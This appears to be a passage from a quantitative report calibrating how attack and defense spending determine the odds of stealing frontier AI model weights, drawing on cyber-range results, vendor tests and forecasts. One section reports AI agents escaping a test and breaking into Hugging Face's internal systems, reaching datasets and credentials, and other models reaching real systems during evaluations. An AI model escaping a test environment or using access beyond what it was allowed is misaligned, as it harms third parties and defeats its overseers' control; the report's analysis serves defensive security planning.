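A second point on the curve determines m. Constantin reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Suppose it was also the cheapest. A common convention places the lowest of 12 observations at 1/13 of the way up the curve, where the odds of success are 1 to 12. Then

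m = log(12) / log(168/50) ≈ 2

This estimate is rough because it relies on one unusually cheap run, the cheapest of 12. Even if the median were exact, chance variation in the cost of that run would give m a 90% range of about 1.0 to 4.5. A fit that used the cost of every run would be much more precise.

The estimate also assumes that the first dollar contributes to success in the same way as the last. But a model has to spend some minimum amount on tokens to carry out the attack at all. If that minimum is $25 and only spending above it counts as effort, m falls to 1.4. If it is $40, m is about 1. Part of the curve's steepness may therefore come from the fixed cost of completing the task.

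The Last Ones gives even less precise results. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 30% of its runs at 100 million tokens. If m is 1, its chance of completing a run by 30 million tokens would have been 11%, and the chance that none of ten runs finished by then would have been 30%. If m is 2, those figures would have been 4% and 69%. Either value is compatible with what AISI observed.

An attacker can also spend more by starting new runs instead of extending a single one. If each run has an independent 30% chance of success, four runs have a 76% chance of at least one success. Quadrupling the spending would therefore multiply the odds of success by 7.4, which corresponds to an m of 1.4. But a simulated network can be reset before every run, while a real security team that notices the first attempt may make the next three harder. McFadyen and colleagues found that, in tests of mathematics,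 software and other subjects, newer models generally gain less from independent restarts because they make better use of one long run.

Averaging success rates over different tasks can hide the effect of spending on each one. Suppose a model needs to spend $1 to solve one task and $1,000 to solve another, and always succeeds once it has spent that much. Its average success rate stays at 50% for any budget in between, which suggests an m of zero, even though spending fully determines success on each task. This could distort estimates of m from AISI's collection of short cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of those tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that some needed 50 million. An analyst should estimate m separately for each target and each model.

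The curve may also stop rising before it reaches 100%. The ratio form implies that enough spending always brings success, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the later version of Mythos Preview leveled off on The Last Ones at an average below the full number of steps. The much older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also leveled off, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. For such models, the equation needs a ceiling below 1. Without one, a plateau caused by the AI's limits would lower the fitted estimate of how much spending matters.

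### Tests on real software

Simulated networks may contain weaknesses that real products don't. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 by the security company Irregular, describes tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in the odds of success |
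|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 10-fold |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4-fold |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1-fold |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | – |

If both models had the same budget, the last column roughly measures how much θ rose from one model to the next. The measure is rough because each row averages over many products. The difficulty labels are also poor substitutes for H, because they are predictions and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

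The elite challenges matter for weight theft because the most valuable models should have the strongest protection. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the model's perfect record on Zero Energy and its rating under OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

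The tests probably used different standards of hardening. A network can have a weak route through it even when its individual products would resist a direct attack, so an AI developer can't rely on buying well-protected products.

Irregular also measured whether the models could avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%. Over the same period, average success on long attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. The improvement in attacking undefended systems may therefore overstate the improvement against a developer with a good monitoring team.

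### Why a range cannot give θ for a defended developer

Calculating θ from a range would require knowing how much its defenses cost. If Zero Energy's defenses cost $2 million, the even-odds spending ratio would be $168 to $2 million, and θ would be about 12,000 if m is 1 and 140 million if m is 2. These numbers are useless for a model of weight theft because AISI's range had no active defenders, while a large part of a developer's security budget pays for people and systems that detect intruders and respond to them.

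Some evidence suggests that active defense makes a large difference. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's settings during the attack. If the attackers would otherwise have succeeded 90% of the time, even the 55% result would mean that the defender had cut their odds of success by a factor of about seven. Alias Robotics sells security products, so this result needs independent confirmation. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), concludes that useful tests now probably need active defenders, although such tests are more expensive and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

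The $168 is also only a small part of an attacker's budget. It pays for tokens, but not for the staff who choose a target and use the result, or for a model without safeguards. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they leave out the cost of getting in.

Other differences make the ranges harder than a real operation. The models worked alone, whereas a state could combine them with human specialists, stolen passwords and an insider.

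A better experiment would vary the defense as well as the attack. In the ratio form, G₅₀ = H·θ^(−1/m), so doubling the defender's spending, H, should double G₅₀, the median cost of a successful attack. Researchers could test this by running the same AI model against one network with two or three security budgets, including the cost of a live security team. If G₅₀ rose much faster than H, the ratio form would be wrong, and a value of θ estimated on a low-budget test network would overstate the danger to a well-funded developer.

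### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's models faced live defenders when they escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an operation that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company recorded more than 17,000 events as the agents moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, such as access keys. Hugging Face found no evidence that they tampered with the public models it hosts.

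AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. AI agents then analyzed the intruder's activity in hours, which the company says would usually take days. But the intruder had reached several systems before the monitoring detected it, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

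Monitoring could be very important against AI attackers because they can take so many actions. Suppose each of 17,000 actions has the same independent chance of triggering a response that ends the attack. The attacker has at least even odds of completing them all only if that chance is about 1 in 25,000 or lower. At 1 in 1,000, the attacker would almost certainly fail. A careful thief would take fewer and less conspicuous actions, so a developer can't count on detection being this likely.

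The case is evidence that AI agents can break into a working company, but it is a single known success with no count of comparable failures. It provides neither q nor H. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents suggest that ordinary security failures still matter a lot, even when the attacker is an advanced model.

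### How AI changes the cost of attack and defense

AI increases what a dollar buys for both sides. If it multiplies attack effort per dollar by a, and defense effort per dollar by d, then it multiplies θ by

(a/d)^m

The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 to $168, which would put a at about 2.6 for that task. The gain for a whole operation depends on how much of the budget goes to work that AI can do. If AI makes 80% of a $10 million operation ten times cheaper, and the cost of human spies and physical access stays the same, the total falls to $2.8 million and a is about 3.6. Even if AI cut the cost of that 80% to zero, a could not exceed 5.

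The same limit applies to defense. Suppose finding flaws takes up 30% of a developer's security budget and becomes ten times cheaper, but installing repairs and watching the network cost as much as before. Then d is only about 1.4. With a at 3.6, θ would rise about 2.6-fold if m is 1 and nearly sevenfold if m is 2. If AI also made repair and monitoring cheaper, much of the attacker's gain could disappear. Bono's erosion effect, in which attackers learn to get around AI defenses, would increase that gain.

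Defenders are finding and fixing more flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says major technology companies now fix hundreds in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, fixed more than a thousand in October 2026. But Dave Chismon, a senior technology officer at the NCSC, argues that AI will favor attackers for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely.

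So far, the field evidence only partly supports that prediction. In early November, officials had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Later that month, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. A developer that fixes known weaknesses quickly therefore has less to fear from these attacks than an average company does. The rise also doesn't show how much the total number of attacks has grown, because attacks with AI could be replacing attacks without it.

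Government trials are starting to test AI for defense. AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, and all of them found problems worth fixing. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a wider effort to try such models in cyber defense across the UK government, because simulations give only a limited understanding of real environments. To estimate d, a trial would also have to measure how much the repairs cost and how much they reduced later attackers' success.

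Safeguards on AI models can also block defenders' work. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July intrusion with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked its requests because the data contained real attack commands. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for defenders it has vetted, and expanded Daybreak, its program for giving them access to such tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models had frequently refused many defenders' requests.

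A frontier developer doesn't have this problem with its own models, because it can use a new one to search its network for weaknesses before outsiders have access to the model. How long that advantage lasts depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up, since anyone can download their weights and remove their safeguards. In 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

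If that gap holds, attackers could have an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, between about March and June 2027. But AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large improvements that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both of those models then exceeded that trend. At the 4.7-month rate, a lag of four to seven months means that open-weight models can complete tasks roughly a third to a little over half as long as those the leading closed models can complete.

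Older abilities also become much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Attackers with small budgets may therefore gain most from open-weight models, while a state can pay for the best model it can get. The NCSC says some attackers already get access to commercial models through illegal resellers, so not every attacker has to wait for an open-weight release.

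## A worked calibration for model weights

Most evidence on cyberattacks concerns targets that are easier or harder to steal than weights, so the first step is to work out how weights differ from those targets. The second step is to choose a chance of success for each of two kinds of attacker and solve for θ and m.

### How weights differ from other data

Size is the main feature that lowers θ. RAND assumes that a frontier model takes up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. But size is a weak protection unless the developer limits how fast data can leave. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, rates a developer's security by whether it can prevent a theft from being completed within two months. Moving 2 terabytes in that time requires an average of only 3 megabits per second. If the developer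 capped outgoing data at 0.5 megabits per second, the same theft would take a year.

Keeping few copies also lowers θ, because the defender can concentrate its spending. In the earlier example of 20 identical paths, each with a θ of 0.05, the overall θ was 1.65. With five paths it would be 0.28. But a developer can't reduce the number of copies indefinitely. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, service to customers over the internet, and installations that another organization runs.

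Constant use raises θ because weights that serve customers have to stay on connected machines, whereas a company can take an old archive offline. Ordinary encryption also doesn't protect the weights while the model is running. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible improvements. Hardware that protects weights and other sensitive components during use came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth. The rankings suggest that weights in use are not yet fully protected, though some of the researchers work for a company that could profit from more security spending.

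Insiders also raise θ. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees of a leading US developer could interact with its weights in late 2024. Dean also assumes that 0.5% of employees with privileged access were already leaking research secrets to a foreign rival, a rate roughly based on spying in the Manhattan Project. If the same rate applied to weights, the chance of at least one compromised employee would be 99% among 1,000 people and 22% among 50. A compromised employee may still fail to copy the weights, especially if staff can use them only through copy-resistant interfaces.

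Weak protection against insiders also helps outsiders. The blog post *AI companies aren't planning to secure* criticizes Anthropic for excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers its safeguards should stop. It argues that many outside groups can hack an insider and gain that insider's access. The constant b₁ should therefore cover insiders who act alone, while a state's chance of success should account for insiders whom that state recruits or hacks.

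Finally, a successful theft is permanent, so the chance of loss grows over the model's useful life even though the odds of a single operation stay the same. A 30% chance each year becomes 51% over two years if the years are independent. Counting two years of spending on both sides leaves G/H unchanged, so θ must be 2.4 times its one-year value. The increase eventually stops mattering because newer models make the old weights less valuable.

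Nobody has measured these effects well enough to multiply a general cyber θ by a correction for each one. Adjusting the chance of success step by step is easier. In CISA's published tests, the red team took control of a network from outside in about 75% of cases. If half of such intrusions reached the weights, and 80% of those ended with a complete copy, the chance of theft would be 75% × 50% × 80% = 30%. If only a quarter reached the weights and half of those finished copying, it would be about 9%. Both sets of fractions are assumptions, but an analyst who uses 30% or 10% has to believe something like them.

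### Substitutes for stealing weights

Distillation gives a rival some of a model's abilities without its weights, and companies used it on a large scale in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

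Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one distillation case involved the company's most capable class of models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies and says that distillation significantly shortened their development and reduced their training costs.

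Security around the weights does little to stop distillation, so these campaigns should not count as weight thefts. Counting them would raise the number of known successes against leading developers from zero to at least six and make θ appear much larger. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack vectors because its study covers mimicking a model as well as copying it, which is another reason not to use its average scores as probabilities of weight theft.

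A race model should account for distillation in the thief's gain. If a stolen model would be worth $1 billion to a rival, and distillation already provides $600 million of that value, theft adds only $400 million. The rival should then spend less on theft, even though θ is the same.

Stolen research ideas are another partial substitute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a thief who stole a year's worth of ideas could train an equally good model with about 65% less computation.

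Ideas are also much easier to move. Dean compares leaking 1 kilobyte of secrets with stealing 2 terabytes of weights and calls the difference around a millionfold, but those figures imply a factor of two billion. Ideas therefore need a separate θ, probably a much higher one. The two thefts overlap slightly because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

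### Solving for m and θ

The equation has two unknowns, so the calibration needs two attackers with different budgets facing the same defense. The example uses a $200 million defense and RAND's budget ceilings for OC4 and OC5.

There seems to be no published estimate of how often either tier would succeed against a developer with today's protection, so the 30% and 90% in the table are illustrative. A high figure for OC5 is consistent with RAND's view that robust protection against states is not currently possible, and with Anthropic's statement that its safeguards aren't meant to stop state programs that specifically target it.

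| Tier | Attack spending (G) | Defense spending (H) | G/H | Assumed chance of theft | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC4 | $10 million | $200 million | 0.05 | 30% | 0.429 | −0.847 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | $200 million | 5 | 90% | 9 | 2.197 |

The decisiveness exponent is the change in log odds divided by the change in log(G/H):

m = (2.197 + 0.847) / (log 5 − log 0.05) = 3.045 / 4.605 = 0.66

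Either row then determines θ. Using OC5, and keeping a third decimal place in m:

log θ = 2.197 − 0.661 × log 5 = 1.133

θ = e^1.133 = 3.1

The even-odds spending ratio follows from both:

θ^(−1/m) = e^(−1.133/0.661) = 0.18

If the attacker and defender spent the same amount, the attacker would succeed 76% of the time. An operation costing about $36 million would have a 50% chance of success against a $200 million defense.

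Now suppose OC4's chance is 10% instead of 30%. Its log odds fall to −2.197, and the same steps give:

m = (2.197 + 2.197) / 4.605 = 0.95

log θ = 2.197 − 0.954 × log 5 = 0.661, so θ = 1.9

θ^(−1/m) = e^(−0.661/0.954) = 0.50

The contest is still offense-dominant, but an attacker now needs $100 million for even odds. Lowering OC4's chance made θ smaller and m larger. An analyst who changed only one would no longer match the assumed chances.

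Because $200 million lies between the two attack budgets, θ comes from interpolation and not from extending the line far beyond the data. The log of θ is a weighted average of the two log odds:

log θ = 0.35 × (log odds for OC4) + 0.65 × (log odds for OC5)

OC5 gets the larger weight because $200 million is closer to $1 billion than to $10 million on a logarithmic scale. The estimate of θ therefore depends more on the most capable attackers, even though experts disagree sharply about them and the public record contains almost nothing about them. Research on how often OC5 operations succeed would improve the estimate more than equally precise research on OC4.

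### How sensitive the answer is

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the first calibration. For the difference form, the θ column gives the odds at equal spending.

| Assumption | m | θ | Even-odds ratio | Attack budget for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First calibration | 0.66 | 3.1 | 0.18 | $36 million |
| OC4 succeeds 10% of the time | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.50 | $100 million |
| OC5 succeeds 70% of the time | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.50 | $100 million |
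| H is $100 million | 0.66 | 2.0 | 0.36 | $36 million |
| H is $400 million | 0.66 | 4.9 | 0.09 | $36 million |
| OC5 faces three years of defense spending | 0.87 | 5.8 | 0.13 | $27 million |
| Marginal cost: attack budgets are a tenth as large | 0.66 | 14 | 0.02 | $3.6 million |
| Full staff cost: $35 million and $1.05 billion | 0.90 | 2.0 | 0.45 | $90 million |
| Difference form | – | 0.77 | 1.43 | $285 million |
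| Attack costs fall tenfold | 0.66 | 14 | 0.02 | $3.6 million |
| Both sides' costs fall tenfold | 0.66 | 3.1 | 0.18 | $36 million |

In the H rows, the analyst corrects a mistaken estimate of defense spending, so the chances of theft stay at 30% and 90%. If attackers succeed that often against a cheaper defense than the analyst thought, each attack dollar must be less effective, and θ falls. The attack budget for even odds stays at $36 million because it depends only on what attackers spend and how often they succeed. This budget is a better summary than θ for an analyst who mainly wants to know which attackers are dangerous today, because it doesn't require knowing H.

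If the developer actually doubled its budget to $400 million, θ would stay at 3.1, and the chance of theft would fall from 30% to 21% for OC4 and from 90% to 85% for OC5.

The first calibration compares OC5's entire budget with only one year of defense spending, H. The row with three years of defense spending corrects this. If an OC5 operation takes three years, it has to overcome $600 million of spending rather than $200 million, so its G/H falls from 5 to 1.7 and θ rises to 5.8. The correction doesn't apply if G and H both measure accumulated investment instead of annual spending.

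Counting only marginal cost changes θ more than any other accounting choice. If an established state pays only a tenth of each budget for one more operation, θ rises to 14.

Of the forms in the table, only the difference form gives a θ below 1. But to fit a 30% chance of success for a $10 million operation and 90% for a $1 billion one, it has to give an attacker who spends nothing an implausible 29% chance. At least one of twenty independent amateurs would then almost certainly steal the weights. A probit curve in log(G/H) avoids this problem and gives almost the same answer as the first calibration, with odds of 2.9 at equal spending and an even-odds ratio of 0.19. The results therefore depend much more on whether the model uses ratios or differences than on whether it uses logit or probit.

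A tenfold fall in attack costs multiplies θ by 10^0.66, or about 4.6. For an OC4 operation that still spends $10 million, the odds of success would rise from 0.43 to 1.96, and the chance from 30% to 66%. In the calibration with an m of 0.95, the same fall in costs would multiply θ by 9 and raise OC4's chance from 10% to 50%. Using marginal cost gives the same numbers, because in both cases attackers get the same effort for a tenth of the money. But using marginal cost only changes how today's attackers are measured, while a fall in attack costs makes theft more likely.

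If defense costs fell tenfold as well, the effects would cancel. In the earlier example, where AI cuts the total cost of an attack by a factor of 3.6, OC4's chance would rise from 30% to 50%.

### Putting ranges on the inputs

Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter, but several could be wrong at once. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for every input from its range, solving for θ and m, and repeating thousands of times. The spread of the resulting θ values gives the range for θ.

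*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), from the research group SaferAI, shows how to get the ranges. It divides an attack into steps, estimates a baseline for each from past cases, threat data and expert review, and connects the steps in a network of linked probabilities. To estimate how much AI helps attackers, it uses benchmark results and a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. For weight theft, the steps could be entering the network, reaching the weights and completing the copy, as in the calculation of the 30% figure.

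The group's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that an explicit structure makes disagreements clear. Two experts who both put OC4's chance at 30% might disagree completely about which step usually stops the thief, and therefore about which defenses are worth buying. The post also says the current models' main limitation is that they infer AI's effect from only two cybersecurity benchmarks. Some experts said the benchmark task they were given had little to do with the step they had to estimate.

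A reader can run a small version of the simulation by hand. Each uncertain input takes three values, with a 50% weight on the central one and 25% on each of the others.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | $50 million | $200 million | $750 million |
| OC4's chance of theft | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| OC5's chance of theft | 70% | 90% | 98% |

Across the 27 combinations, the weighted median of θ is 3.1, and 83% of the weight lies between 0.8 and 9.4. θ exceeds 1 in combinations with 88% of the weight. The median attack budget for even odds is $36 million, with 94% of the weight between $10 million and $100 million. These percentages describe confidence in the assumptions and would change with a different set of ranges.

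The ranges leave out some serious opinions. *Implications of the AI security gap* quotes RAND on its experts' disagreement. Some thought SL3 protection was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could be "a significant hurdle" to a top-priority state operation. If the optimists are right and OC4 and OC5 succeed only 10% and 20% of the time, θ is about 0.2 and the contest favors the defender. Giving that view some weight in the simulation would lower the probability that θ exceeds 1 by nearly the same amount.

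Drawing every input independently can also give misleading ranges. A developer that is careless in ways neither G nor H measures will be more vulnerable to both tiers, so the two tiers' chances of success should usually rise and fall together. Ignoring this link understates the uncertainty about θ. A high H should also make theft less likely, and ignoring that link makes the range for θ too wide. The simulation should reject any draw in which OC4 succeeds more often than OC5, because that would mean an attacker who spends more against the same defense is less likely to succeed.

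The analyst should run a separate simulation for each accounting choice instead of including the choice in the random draws, because whether G is a marginal or a full cost depends on the decision being modeled. With attack budgets a tenth as large, θ exceeds 1 in all 27 combinations. With the full staff costs from the sensitivity table, θ exceeds 1 in combinations with 78% of the weight.

### Checking against the record

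No theft from a leading developer has been publicly confirmed, and the calibrated probabilities should be consistent with that. If each operation succeeds with probability q, and a fraction d of thefts becomes public, the chance that n independent operations produce no known theft is (1 − dq)ⁿ. The table shows the largest number of operations for which that chance is at least 5%.

| Tier and chance of theft | All thefts become public | 30% do | 10% do |
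|---|---|---|---|
| OC4 at 30% | 8 | 31 | 98 |
| OC4 at 10% | 28 | 98 | 298 |
| OC5 at 90% | 1 | 9 | 31 |

The first calibration therefore holds only if states have rarely tried to steal weights or most thefts stay secret. If 30% of thefts are disclosed, it allows at most 31 serious OC4 operations against the leading developers over about four years. RAND thinks that each leading state could carry out more than 400 such operations in that time. If a state had devoted even a tenth of them to stealing weights, a theft would probably be publicly known by now, unless fewer than 30% of thefts are disclosed.

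The record also weakly favors the lower chance for OC4. Suppose there have been 12 serious OC4 operations and 30% of thefts become public. A clean record then has a probability of 32% if q is 30% and 69% if q is 10%. Someone who initially considered the two values equally likely should now put about 68% on the lower one. If there had been only two operations, the record would hardly change their view.

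A less capable attacker provides another check on the calibrations. The first calibration gives a $1 million OC3 operation an 8.6% chance of stealing the weights, and the version with OC4 at 10% gives it a 1.2% chance. Dean defines each security level (SL) as a 95% chance of stopping the matching tier of attacker from stealing the weights in under two months, and expected US developers to reach SL3 in 2026. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3.

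If developers now exactly meet Dean's level 3 standard, an OC3 attacker has a 5% chance of success in two months, or about 10% over a four-month operation if the two periods are independent. This is close to the first calibration. But the 5% is part of Dean's definition of level 3, not a measured success rate, and some developers may not have reached level 3.

### Comparing with forecasts of weight theft

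In Dean's scenario, China steals the most advanced US model in early 2027, and the US government then takes about a year to help the country's leading developer reach level 5. Dean also polled security professionals at AI security workshops and reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030, which Dean takes to mean that current security is far from adequate against states. The forecast is consistent with a 90% chance for OC5, but it isn't independent evidence for that number, because Dean uses RAND's tiers and drew on the opinions of people who probably knew RAND's work.

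In May 2026, the Manifold prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 a theft of proprietary weights through a cyberattack. Traders use play money and the market was small. One automated trader estimated 18% and bet against the market price.

The forecasts covered four companies over the remaining seven months, or 2.3 lab-years. If thefts occur at random, the market's 41% implies 0.23 disclosed thefts per lab-year, and the automated trader's 18% implies 0.09. The previous 12 lab-years, which had no known theft, give an average estimate of 0.08 and a 95% upper bound of 0.25. The trader's rate is close to the average and the market's is just below the upper bound, so the trader's forecast fits the past better. The market may still have been right to expect more attacks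 as models became more valuable.

The calibration can match either forecast if the assumed number of attempts is adjusted. If OC4 operations succeed 30% of the time and 30% of thefts become public, each attempt has a 9% chance of leading to a disclosed theft. An 18% forecast then corresponds to about one serious attempt per developer per year, and a 41% forecast to about 2.5. A forecast of theft can't determine θ unless the forecasters also say how many attempts they expect.

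Longer-term questions have attracted few forecasters. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier*, which covers theft or leaks before 2030, had only six forecasters at the end of 2024. It also counts accidental leaks, which provide little evidence about the balance between attack and defense.

### Common errors

A common mistake is to use the ratio of defense spending to attack spending as θ. In the example, the developer spends 20 times as much as an OC4 attacker and a fifth as much as an OC5 attacker. Using these ratios would give a θ of 20 for one attacker and 0.2 for the other, although both face the same defense and the calibrated value is 3.1.

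Mixing attacker tiers is just as damaging. Combining OC5's 90% chance with OC4's $10 million budget gives a θ of 65 when m is 0.66. Combining OC4's 30% chance with OC5's $1 billion budget gives 0.15. This error is easy to make because news reports tend to describe what elite state hackers can do, while published prices come mostly from cheaper operations.

The third error is to use one θ for every level of security. The first calibration describes the kind of protection developers have today. If it also held at much higher spending, reducing OC5's chance of theft to 5% would cost about $477 billion a year, an absurd estimate for SL5. A developer that moves to isolated networks and specialized hardware is buying a different kind of protection, so the relationship between spending and risk should change.

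Suppose SL5 costs $2 billion a year and meets Dean's standard of stopping OC5 95% of the time. With m still at 0.66, θ at that level would be 0.08, about 37 times lower than today's 3.1. Using today's θ would give OC5 a 66% chance of success against a defense designed to hold it to 5%. A race model in which developers can move from SL3 to SL5 therefore needs at least two values of θ, and the SL5 value will remain a guess until someone builds and tests that protection.
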